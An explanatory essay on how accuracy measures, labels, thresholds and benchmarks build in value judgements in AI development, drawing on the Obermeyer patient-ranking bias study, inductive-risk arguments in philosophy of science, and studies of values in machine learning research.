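# Performance Metrics and Ethical Considerations in AI Development

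## What are performance metrics and normative considerations in AI development?

A performance metric is a number that measures how well, how cheaply or at what scale an AI system does its task. Examples include the share of questions a model answers correctly, the price of each answer and the number of people the system can serve at once. A normative consideration is a reason about what ought to be done, based on values such as fairness, safety, privacy, avoiding harm and people's freedom to make their own decisions. Practitioners, the people who build, test, manage or review AI systems, have to deal with both. Normative considerations have to be argued for and can't be compared at a glance the way metrics can.

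### One system from problem to launch

One real system illustrates most of the vocabulary. Hospitals and insurers in the United States run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so health systems buy software that ranks patients by predicted need. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Outsiders seldom get to examine them, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had access to its inputs, its scores and the quantity its makers had built it to predict, and could compare these with the health of about 49,600 patients at a large academic hospital.

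Development starts with *problem formulation*, which means turning something an organisation wants into something a computer can predict. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a bank wants to know who is creditworthy but instead predicts the probability that a borrower misses a payment. The health system wants to know who would benefit most from extra care. No record contains that, because it depends on how each patient would fare both with the programme and without it. So developers assume that the neediest patients benefit most, and then look for a *proxy* for need, a measurable stand-in for what they cannot measure directly. The makers of this tool chose the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

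Performance metrics already influence the choice of what to predict. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a corporate data science team that repeatedly reformulated its task as it learned what data it had and what it could predict. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care about how they choose a target. The interviewees wanted a target that was valid, meaning that it captured what they were after, but also simple, portable, affordable and easy to predict. One of their strategies was to replace a target that failed on one of these criteria. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but a target can evidently be dropped because models score badly on it, whatever its other merits.

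The next stage is assembling the data. The patient tool used a year of insurance claims, covering age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its makers deliberately left race out. Simple measures, such as how many records there are and how complete they are, determine who is included at this stage. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016), which tested tools of this kind for the Society of Actuaries, excluded people without prescription data, people with less than a full year of enrolment and people with any care paid for at a flat rate per head. Each exclusion had a sensible technical reason, but together they removed 53% of the people in the database, including almost all newborns.

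Developers then train the model by adjusting it over many past cases until its predictions come as close as possible to the known answers, called *labels*. They judge each change by the error that remains. In this tool the label was a dollar amount, so a change counted as an improvement if it brought the predicted amount closer to the real one.

To test how much the choice of label matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

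| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly on costs and illness, so a team comparing them on performance alone might have little reason to prefer one. Yet the proportion of Black patients at the top of the list nearly doubles from one label to another. The cause is the use of spending as a proxy for illness. At the same level of illness, Black patients generated about $1,801 less in medical spending a year, probably in part because they faced obstacles to getting care and had worse relationships with providers. A model that predicts spending accurately will therefore underestimate their illness.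 There were still sensible reasons to choose spending, since the programmes exist partly to save money, insurance claims record spending well, and the rest of the industry had chosen it too.

Developers usually have several candidate models by now, and *model selection* is the choice among them. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the routine: set some data aside, run every candidate on it, and keep the one with the best score. Hileman and Steele's comparison of 42 risk-scoring models, on a sample of a million people, does much the same for buyers. One of their scores was R-squared,

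$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - f_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what person $i$ actually cost, $f_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average cost. A model that guessed the average for everybody would score 0, and a perfect one 100%. The 23 models that forecast the following year's costs scored between 8.6% and 24.8%, which looks like a large gap between worst and best. But when the same models predicted the average cost of groups of 10,000 people, their typical errors all fell between 2.8% and 3.1%. An insurer that cares about totals could take almost any of them, while a hospital picking out individuals could not. Hileman and Steele warn readers against relying on R-squared alone. They also reported results separately for different groups of people, a practice that goes by the name of *disaggregated evaluation*. Their groups were illness, age and sex, level of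 spending, generosity of insurance, and region. Race was not among them.

Using a ranking to make decisions requires a cutoff. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment in a care programme, and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. A cutoff can produce two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a case wrongly flagged, here a patient who gets a place without needing it. A *false negative* is a case wrongly missed, here a patient who needs a place but doesn't get one. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines *accuracy* as the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions, so a model with 40 right and 10 wrong is 80% accurate. This formula gives both errors the same weight, though a patient who goes without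 needed care might consider a false negative worse.

The decision to launch also involves cost, latency and scalability. *Cost* is the money needed to build and run the system, often stated per prediction or, for a chatbot, per query. *Latency* is the delay between a request and its answer. It matters a great deal in a conversation but hardly at all for a list that a hospital draws up once per enrolment period. *Scalability* is how far a system can grow, in users or requests, before it slows down, breaks or becomes too expensive. These considerations can shape a design from the beginning. For example, Wakely Consulting Group, one of the vendors in the actuaries' comparison, limited the number of inputs to its model so that customers would have less work running it.

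### Tests before launch and after it

The actuaries compared the forecasting models in an *offline evaluation*, a test on stored cases before real users see the system. They gave the models claims from 2012 and checked the predictions against costs from 2013. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets developers who have never met compare their models. *Valuation Pipelines in AI* (Mouser, 2025), a philosopher's account in the Blog of the APA of how AI researchers pick their measures, also defines a benchmark as a challenge to everyone else to do better.

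Companies use cheap offline tests to cut a long list of ideas down to a few worth trying on live users, according to *Recommender Systems* (2023). They then run an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign users to one of two versions of a product and compare the results. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) lists revenue, clicks and time spent on the platform as the typical metrics companies use to decide whether to adopt the new version.

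A model that wins in offline tests may well lose in a live A/B test. *Economic Recommender Systems* (2023) attributes this largely to a change of metric, because offline tests mostly measure how well a system predicts what is relevant to a user, while live tests measure what the business earns from it. A health system could run an A/B test by ranking half its patients with the old tool and half with a new one, then counting emergency visits a year later, though it might choose a different tool if it counted dollars instead.

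Some companies adopt a *North Star metric*, a single number they use to judge a product and the teams that work on it. A video service might choose hours watched. A care programme might choose hospital admissions avoided or money saved, but a team working towards one of these would not always improve the other.

After launch, developers still need to monitor a model because it may be used on people unlike those in its training data. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data that represent Boston well and Indianapolis badly. For the patient tool, the natural check is to compare predicted spending with actual spending, and the tool would have passed. Splitting the spending figures by race shows little difference. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The gap appears when illnesses are counted instead. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black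 patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues reported this to the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A trial version trained to predict a combination of health and cost removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

### What makes a consideration normative

The patient tool shows that accuracy and cost are ethical concerns as well as measures of efficiency. Care programmes have limited places, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* stresses in revisiting the case, so giving a place to the wrong patient deprives a sicker one. Accuracy is therefore an ethical good if the tool predicts the right thing. Low cost is also an ethical good, since a hospital can spend the savings on nurses, and a tool cheap enough for a small rural hospital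 may reach patients whom an expensive one would not. Wanting to predict spending was not sinister, since spending was already recorded in the claims database, while health has many dimensions and no single precise measure. The choice of what to measure matters at least as much as whether developers' aims are good.

However, better measurement will not settle every normative question. In 2018, 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives were women. If an image search for "CEO" returned 5% women, it would accurately reflect those companies, but one could still ask whether a search engine should show that result. Suresh and Guttag would put that question to the people affected, among others, because even perfect data would not settle it. Google changed its results to show more women. The care programme raises a similar question. Extra help could go to the sickest patients, to those whom it would help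 most, or to those whose treatment would save the most money. A good model could serve any of these aims, so its quality is no reason to prefer one over another.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) names the decisions involved in turning an aim into a number. It reports interviews with 19 practitioners who build products on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A *construct* is what one wants to assess, such as health need. A *measurement* is a way of observing it, such as a count of chronic illnesses or a doctor's opinion. A *metric* is a measurement expressed as a number, and a *criterion* is the standard that counts as good enough. Each step can go wrong. For example, a test may fail to measure its construct (a failure of *construct validity*), and a sound measure may become less reliable once people optimise for it (*Goodhart's law*).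 Setting the criterion is also a normative decision, because it requires a value judgement. In their actuarial report, Hileman and Steele cite a proposal that a model is reasonably accurate for a group if its predictions come within 10% of that group's actual costs, and add that the margin should depend on the potential consequences of bias.

### Three views of the relation

On one view, metrics are neutral tools and values belong to whoever uses the system. Hileman and Steele come close to this view in practice by offering many measures, so that each buyer can choose one that fits their business problem. The doctors in the patient case could use their own judgement, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

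Others hold that metrics already contain value judgements. Mouser argues that deciding what any fairness metric counts and leaves out also means deciding what fairness is, even before an ethicist or regulator is involved.

One can also think metrics are necessary and still want other kinds of judgement alongside them. Van der Maden and colleagues defend the informal inspections that practitioners call "vibe checks" on this ground, arguing that language models will still need them even as metrics improve. They cite the Google team behind NotebookLM, which found that neither yes-or-no ratings nor rating scales were adequate for judging whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining.

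## How does the choice of an accuracy measure decide whose errors count?

An accuracy score turns a count of mistakes into a percentage. Before counting, somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, how much a false positive matters compared with a false negative, and whether to combine the mistakes that affect different people into one total. The standard formulas already assume answers to these questions, so developers who use them can decide who bears a system's errors without meaning to.

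### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people are screened for a disease that 100 of them have. Model A misses 40 of the sick and raises 50 false alarms, so it makes 90 mistakes and is 99.1% accurate. Model B misses only 10 but raises 290 false alarms, so it makes 300 mistakes and is 97.0% accurate. A is more accurate than B, but so is a program that labels everyone healthy. That program makes 100 mistakes and is 99.0% accurate, but it finds none of the sick.

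Replacing A with B would find 30 more sick people but cause 240 more false alarms, or 8 for each extra case found. B is therefore the better model if missing a case is more than 8 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely for a deadly disease with a cheap and harmless follow-up test, but it may not be if the follow-up is risky surgery. The table shows the total harm under two views of how bad a miss is, counting each false alarm as one unit.

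| Rule | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Harm if a miss counts 1 | Harm if a miss counts 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 99.1% | 90 | 850 |
| Model B | 10 | 290 | 97.0% | 300 | 490 |
| Call everyone healthy | 100 | 0 | 99.0% | 100 | 2,000 |
| Flag everyone | 0 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 9,900 | 9,900 |

The same reasoning gives a rule for individual cases. Suppose a model puts a person's probability of being ill at $p$. Flagging that person does harm only if they are healthy, so the expected harm is $(1-p)$ times the cost of a false positive, $C_{FP}$. Leaving them alone does harm only if they are ill, so the expected harm is $p$ times the cost of a false negative, $C_{FN}$. Flagging is the better choice when

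$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Someone with a 10% chance of being ill would get the all-clear under the first threshold and a follow-up test under the second.

The formula can also be used to work out how a given threshold weighs the two errors. A threshold of $t$ makes sense only if a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false alarm, so a threshold of 20% implies that a miss is four times as bad. A team that leaves its threshold at 50% has treated the two errors as equally bad, whether or not anyone on the team believes they are.

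The rule holds under three conditions. The probabilities must be accurate, so that about 10% of the people with a score of 10% are ill. Correct decisions must do no harm themselves, and there must be enough follow-up tests for everyone flagged. A care programme with a fixed number of places fails the last condition, because the hospital works down the ranking until the places run out. The judgement about harm is then made when the budget is set, since the budget determines the number of places.

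The formula also weighs false alarms against misses in the same way for everyone, although the same mistake can hurt some people more than others. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson discusses COMPAS, a commercial program that American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of it and found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants as future criminals as it was white defendants. Johnson cites an argument that being Black already brings disproportionate harm in the US criminal justice system, so a false alarm may do a Black defendant more harm. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss for one defendant and only equally bad for another, their thresholds are 2/3 and 1/2. It remains an open question whether a court may use different thresholds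 for different people, and which error rates should match across groups, since the common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

### Averaging over unequal groups

Now suppose that 90% of a product's users belong to one group and 10% to another. Model C is right 95% of the time for the larger group and 75% of the time for the smaller one. Model D manages 93% and 90%. Their averages are

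$$0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 75 = 93.0 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 93 + 0.1 \times 90 = 92.7$$

so C wins. With one prediction for each of 10,000 users, C makes 700 mistakes and D makes 730. Choosing C spares the larger group 180 mistakes and costs the smaller group 150. In proportion, 2 in every 100 members of the larger group gain, while 15 in every 100 members of the smaller group lose.

The argument for C is that if every mistake matters equally, 30 fewer mistakes is an improvement, and counting the smaller group's mistakes more heavily means counting other people's less. The argument for D is that C is wrong one time in four for members of the smaller group, while members of the larger group would hardly notice the difference between the two models. Someone who gives priority to the worst off will compare the smaller group's accuracy, 75% with C and 90% with D, and choose D. Someone who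 gives each group equal weight will compare averages of 85.0% and 91.5% and also choose D. Developers who use a plain average accept the argument for C before they have considered the arguments for D.

A small change in the makeup of the test data would also reverse the ranking. C and D tie when the smaller group makes up 2/17 of the test data, or about 11.8%, so D would rank higher if that share were 12% instead of 10%. The group's share of the test data may differ from its share of users, so the choice of model can depend on whose records were easiest to collect.

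A similar problem arises in medicine when one dose has to suit everybody. Johnson gives the example of the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials did not account for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on impaired driving found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous.

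Disaggregated evaluation would reveal the gap between 95% and 75%, but only if someone had thought to separate those two groups. To choose a model, a team that publishes both figures still has to decide how many mistakes in one group it will accept to avoid a mistake in the other.

### Choosing what to predict

Splitting the results by race would not have exposed the fault in the patient-ranking tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, as long as accuracy was measured in dollars. A model that predicts the wrong thing can pass every test its makers set, so this fault is harder to detect than a bad weighting or a misleading average.

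The study compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. The researchers could check each score against several outcomes in the year that followed, including spending, diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Their test was *calibration*, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcome on average, whatever their race:

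$$E[Y \mid R, W] = E[Y \mid R, B]$$

Here $R$ is the risk score, $W$ and $B$ stand for White and Black patients, and $Y$ is whatever outcome one cares about. The assessment of the tool depends on the choice of $Y$.

The tool passes the test when $Y$ is spending but fails it when $Y$ is health. Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers estimated that the gap in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and that the gap in blood sugar implied a 30% difference.

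To see how this affected places in the care programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking. They compared the White patient who had only just made the cutoff with the Black patient who had only just missed it. If the Black patient was sicker, they swapped the two, repeating this until the next pair were equally ill. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, the share of Black patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows the size of the bias more than it predicts what a better tool would achieve, because the swaps relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which cannot be known in advance. When the researchers used their own model of chronic conditions, the share was only 26.7%.

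Part of the $1,801 gap in yearly spending between equally ill Black and White patients reflects their mix of illnesses, since the gap shrank to $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions. Lack of insurance cannot explain the gap, because everyone in the study was insured. The kind of care also differed, with Black patients having lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that transport, work and childcare may keep some patients from getting care. In a trial they cite, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

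Even a hospital that cared only about money might have done better to use avoidable costs as the label instead of total costs, because care programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and they raise spending on primary care and help at home.

Changing the label could also have given the same number of places to sicker patients. The patients actually enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. Choosing the same number of patients by worst predicted health would have reached 7.6% of those conditions, and 29.2% of the patients chosen would have been Black instead of 19.2%. The trial version that removed 84% of the excess illness changed only the label and kept the same data, inputs and training process, which is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. But a count of illnesses may not be the right label either, because people who seldom see a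 doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The count could therefore still understate the needs of those with the worst access to care.

Other fields have similar problems. Obermeyer and colleagues mention credit scores that reflect inequalities in pay, policing software that predicts recorded crime and therefore depends on where the police look, and hiring tools that predict supervisors' ratings.

This was partly a technical error that better engineering would remove, since the tool's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs. But an insurer that wanted only to forecast its bills would have had no complaint. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of failure: a proxy can miss the intended goal, or a system can serve the goals of some people at the expense of others. LaCroix wants developers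 to ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". A better proxy for need would fix the first kind of failure, but it would not settle whether patients' needs should come before the insurer's budget.

### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science were debating how error and value are connected long before anyone used machine learning in hospitals. Many of them held what is now called the *value-free ideal*. It allows moral and political values to influence which questions scientists study and what others do with the answers, but not which conclusions scientists accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can live up to this ideal. He set aside the easy objections that scientists are human and that choosing a topic involves values, because his opponents could reply that such things lie outside scientific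 method. His own argument is about the method itself:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner compares two claims, that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poisonous ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. We would rightly demand much more evidence for the first. He also discusses the *significance level*, the risk of a false positive that researchers accept when they test a hypothesis. A level of 5% means accepting a false alarm one time in twenty when there is nothing to find, and Rudner cites a statistics textbook for the point that the customary levels have no rigid theoretical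 basis. The flagging threshold above expresses his argument in numbers. Evidence is "strong enough" at 50% when the ratio is 1 to 1, and at about 4.8% when it is 20 to 1.

*Inductive risk* is the possibility of drawing a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument from the final verdict to earlier stages of research, such as choosing methods and describing data. Her examples came from studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. In one, summarised in the reading notes *Douglas on choices and values in science*, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their livers. Over 14 years, three groups judged the tissue slides and reached different results because they had different standards for what counts as a cancerous lesion. A strict standard avoids false positives, but it may miss real cancers and make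 dioxin look less dangerous than it is.

Slides like these could easily be used to train a machine learning model. A model that learned from the strictest group would give lower probabilities of cancer than one that learned from the most lenient. The difference would come from a judgement about error that somebody made before training, and adjusting the threshold afterwards would not necessarily undo it.

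### Can developers report probabilities and leave the decision to others?

The best-known reply to Rudner, Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), rejects the first step of his argument, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Jeffrey argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists do neither. They work out how probable the hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk?*, by Henschen, adapts Jeffrey's example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A 95% probability that the batch is safe might be good enough for a test on mice, but surely not for one on children. No single verdict of "safe" suits both uses, but anyone deciding how to use the batch can use the 95% figure.

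Rudner anticipated this, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders respond that having a degree of confidence is not an act of acceptance, which seems fair, because one can be 70% sure of rain without first deciding to be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's reasoning but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that they cannot avoid value judgements in practice. Johnson adds that Jeffrey's picture may fit software better than people, because scientists do not have exact probabilities in their heads, while a machine learning program might come closer to having them.

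However, many programs do more than report. Johnson imagines software that recognises human shapes. If it switches on the lights in an office, 75% accuracy would be annoying but tolerable. If it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, we should demand near perfection. The car must either brake or not brake, and nobody else can study the probability first and choose. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as braking for nothing. The car should then brake whenever the chance that someone is in the way exceeds about 0.01%. An engineer has to put some such number into the car, directly or through other design choices. So for a system that acts by itself, Jeffrey's reply at most moves the value judgement from the part of the software that estimates to the part that acts.

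Leaving the choice of threshold to the user can still be worthwhile. If a supplier delivers probabilities without a built-in threshold, a hospital with plenty of nurses can set a lower one than a hospital with few, and it is clear who chose. The maker of COMPAS describes its product in roughly this way. Its guide for practitioners lists five steps in managing a case, and the score is part of the first, assessment. Staff then interpret the score, make a plan, carry it out and evaluate the results. A judge could use the same score to refuse bail or to offer help with staying out of trouble, and a false alarm would have very different consequences in the two cases. But people don't always treat a score as just one piece of evidence. Johnson cites research in which risk scores influenced judges' rulings, often widening the differences in sentences for people from marginalised groups.

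The doctors who reviewed the patient-ranking tool's referrals were doing what Jeffrey recommends, yet they corrected only a small part of the bias. In another simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues kept enrolment from each band of the original score the same but gave the places to the patients with the worst predicted health in that band. The share of Black patients rose to 26.9%, so better selection was possible even with the flawed score. Doctors might have done more if they had known that the score predicted spending. But Jeffrey's division of labour begins only after someone has chosen the outcome whose probability will be reported.

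### Is any part of an algorithm value-free?

Johnson concludes that even a superhuman engineer, with no prejudices and no employer to please, could not build a value-free algorithm that people would actually use. One of her reasons is inductive risk. Another starts from the fact that any set of data is compatible with many patterns, so a learning program needs further assumptions to choose among them. Defenders of the value-free ideal reply that these assumptions can be purely *epistemic*, or concerned only with what helps us find the truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed five epistemic virtues: accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness.

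Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson doubts that one can separate epistemic values from social ones. If accepted theories overlook women, a seemingly neutral preference for consistency with those theories helps keep women overlooked. She reads the Ambien case the same way. It is simpler to treat all patients as having one kind of body, and in practice researchers took the male body as standard.

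Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, finds some of this reasoning too quick. He examines a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They based its design on facts about images, such as that a feature detector that works in one part of a picture will probably work in another. This is a reason to expect correct answers, and the fact that the designers live in a society does not make it a political one. Yet Sterkenburg agrees with Johnson that other considerations always come in. The obvious way to score the network is to count its misreadings, but the training method could not work with such a count. The team therefore used squared error, a practical choice that the truth did not require.

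Sterkenburg's account seems more useful to a developer than the claim that every choice is value-laden, because it distinguishes choices that are likely to affect particular people from those that are not. Squared error may be harmless in recognizing digits, but it is less obviously harmless in predicting patients' medical spending, where being wrong by $20,000 about one patient counts as much as being wrong by $2,000 about each of a hundred. Choosing squared error is therefore a judgement about whose errors matter, like weighing misses against false alarms, and it affects the model before anyone chooses a cutoff. Sterkenburg does not assess the argument from inductive risk, but notes that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument for his conclusion.

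*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* declares the value-free ideal in machine learning "dead and buried" and treats the remaining problem as telling legitimate influences of values from illegitimate ones. A hospital might lower its threshold for treatment because untreated patients die, or raise it because treating them is expensive. Both decisions put a value judgement into the same formula, and defending either one requires arguing about what the hospital owes its patients.

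## What do AI research papers and benchmarks reward?

Product teams usually borrow metrics and test sets from published research, so researchers have often weighed one kind of error against another years before a product exists. The qualities researchers praise in their own papers, and the ways they test their models, are therefore evidence about the judgements that developers adopt.

### What authors say in favour of their work

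*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), the founding study on this question, examined the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Conference papers are short, and their authors must persuade reviewers from the same community, so what they choose to emphasise is a fair guide to what they think the community wants.

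Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and annotated over 3,500 sentences. They noted every *value* that a sentence promoted, meaning any property it presented as desirable in research. They started with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them, so if few ethical values appeared in the results, it wasn't because the researchers hadn't looked for them. They also graded how well each paper connected its work to a need in society and how far it discussed possible harm.

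Pairs of researchers annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87.0% of their decisions about values. That figure overstates their reliability because most of the 75 possible values are missing from any one sentence, so two readers will often agree simply by leaving the same values unmarked. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.45, or moderate. The grades for societal need and harm were more reliable, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.79. Another team might label many individual sentences differently, but the main differences between values are far too large for that to matter.

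Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Autonomy, justice and respect for persons appeared in none. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, and another 17% named one without explaining how the work would serve it. Only 4% rigorously connected the work to a need. Potential harms went unmentioned in 98% of the papers, including those on face-swapping and on identifying people in images.

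Authors nearly always used "performance" to mean the average correctness of individual predictions, with each prediction weighted equally. By this measure, a model that is wrong one time in four for a minority can score higher than a model that works about equally well for everyone. Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of alternatives. Authors also used "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy, which leaves no obvious word for a model that has become safer without becoming more accurate.

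Meanwhile, the papers' ties to companies multiplied.

| Share of papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a big technology company | 13% | 47% |
| A company tie through an author or funding | 45% | 79% |
| A big technology company tie through an author or funding | 21% | 66% |

Birhane and colleagues consider this consistent with values that concentrate power in already powerful institutions. They may be right, but they did not compare the values in earlier and later papers, so we cannot tell from their figures whether priorities changed as corporate money arrived. Companies may also have been drawn to the field because its researchers already valued accuracy and scale.

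The sample is also limited to the most cited papers, which show what the community amplified and may differ from the average paper. The latest date from 2019, before NeurIPS began requiring authors to write about broader impacts. Silence about harm can also be reasonable. One paper presents fast algorithms for projecting a vector onto a geometric shape called the ℓ1-ball, and it is hard to say what dangers it should have discussed. That excuse does not apply to the face-swapping papers, because their dangers are easy to identify.

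In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) examined more papers in less depth. They defined ten values, including one for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics and another for implications for society. After labelling 1,032 sentences by hand, they built word lists to detect each value and ran them on 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, covering 32 subfields of computer science. The lists had F1 scores between 0.71 and 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both missed cases and false alarms lower the score.

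Priorities vary a good deal between fields. Abstracts in computer vision highlight performance, generalisability and novelty, while those on operating systems highlight efficiency and performance. Researchers in fields that combine computing with another discipline, such as human-computer interaction, mention openness more often, and novelty and efficiency less often. So the pattern Birhane and colleagues found at least partly reflects the customs of particular communities.

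Over the decade, authors in AI fields wrote more about seven of the ten values. Jiang and colleagues think this is because researchers have learned to state their values more clearly. That seems right, and it is a reason not to read the increase as a change in priorities, because when seven values rise together, their order of importance may stay the same. Word lists are also an imprecise way to measure values. Birhane and colleagues tried automatic labelling on the papers in their own study and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot. Abstracts also have little room to discuss harm, even if the full paper does.

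### How researchers test their models

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences, half on language and half on vision, published between 2017 and 2021. Researchers evaluated a model in 195 of them. Some form of accuracy appeared in 76 papers, and an F-score or its equivalent for images in 74. While 175 papers reported results on data from the same source as the training data, only 53 reported results on data from anywhere else (some did both). Just 31 included a check on whether a difference between models could be due to chance. Papers rarely reported results separately for different groups, and none included a fairness analysis, although fairness was already a well-known concern in machine learning.

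The popularity of the F1 score deserves a closer look, because researchers often recommend it as a cure for the faults of accuracy. It is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of cases correctly flagged, $FP$ the number of false positives and $FN$ the number of false negatives. In the earlier screening example, Model A (60 sick people found, 40 missed, 50 false alarms) has an F1 of 120/210, or 0.57, and Model B (90 found, 10 missed, 290 false alarms) has 180/480, or 0.38. The program that calls everyone healthy scores 0, so F1 does expose a trick that accuracy rewards. But swapping the numbers of false positives and false negatives leaves the score unchanged. F1 therefore prefers Model A by a wide margin, however deadly the disease.

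Average accuracy on familiar data is a sensible test of whether a new learning method learns better than its rivals, and Hutchinson and colleagues do not accuse these researchers of bad science. But a hospital or a bus company needs to know what will happen if it uses a particular model. Problems arise when developers use the researchers' test to answer that question, which requires six assumptions. Suppose, for example, that a city is choosing a model to detect pedestrians for its driverless buses.

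1. Only consequences matter (*consequentialism*). The city looks at what the model will do on the road. It does not ask whether the people in the training images agreed to appear there, or whether the workers who labelled them earned a decent wage.
2. The model can be judged apart from its surroundings (*abstractability from context*). The evaluation covers images and labels only. Yet pedestrians may step out more boldly once they learn that the buses always stop, and a safety driver may stop paying attention.
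3. Once the model has made its predictions, the images themselves no longer matter (*input myopia*). The city learns how many pedestrians the model missed, but not whether they were on the pavement or crossing the road, or whether many of them used wheelchairs.
4. Every effect can be expressed as a number, and the numbers can be averaged (*quantifiability*). A broken leg and a late arrival go on the same scale, and many punctual passengers can make up for one injured pedestrian.
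5. All failures are equally bad (*equivalent failures*). Driving into a child counts the same as braking for a shadow.
6. The test data resemble the place where the model will be used (*test data validity*). A model tested on sunny Californian streets should then do as well in a Norwegian winter.

A city that accepts all six assumptions can choose its buses by the share of test images that each model labels correctly. Few real buyers would do this, but Hutchinson and colleagues argue that even careful evaluations usually drop only one or two of the assumptions. For instance, an engineer who tests the model on snowy streets no longer takes the test data for granted, but may still count every mistake equally.

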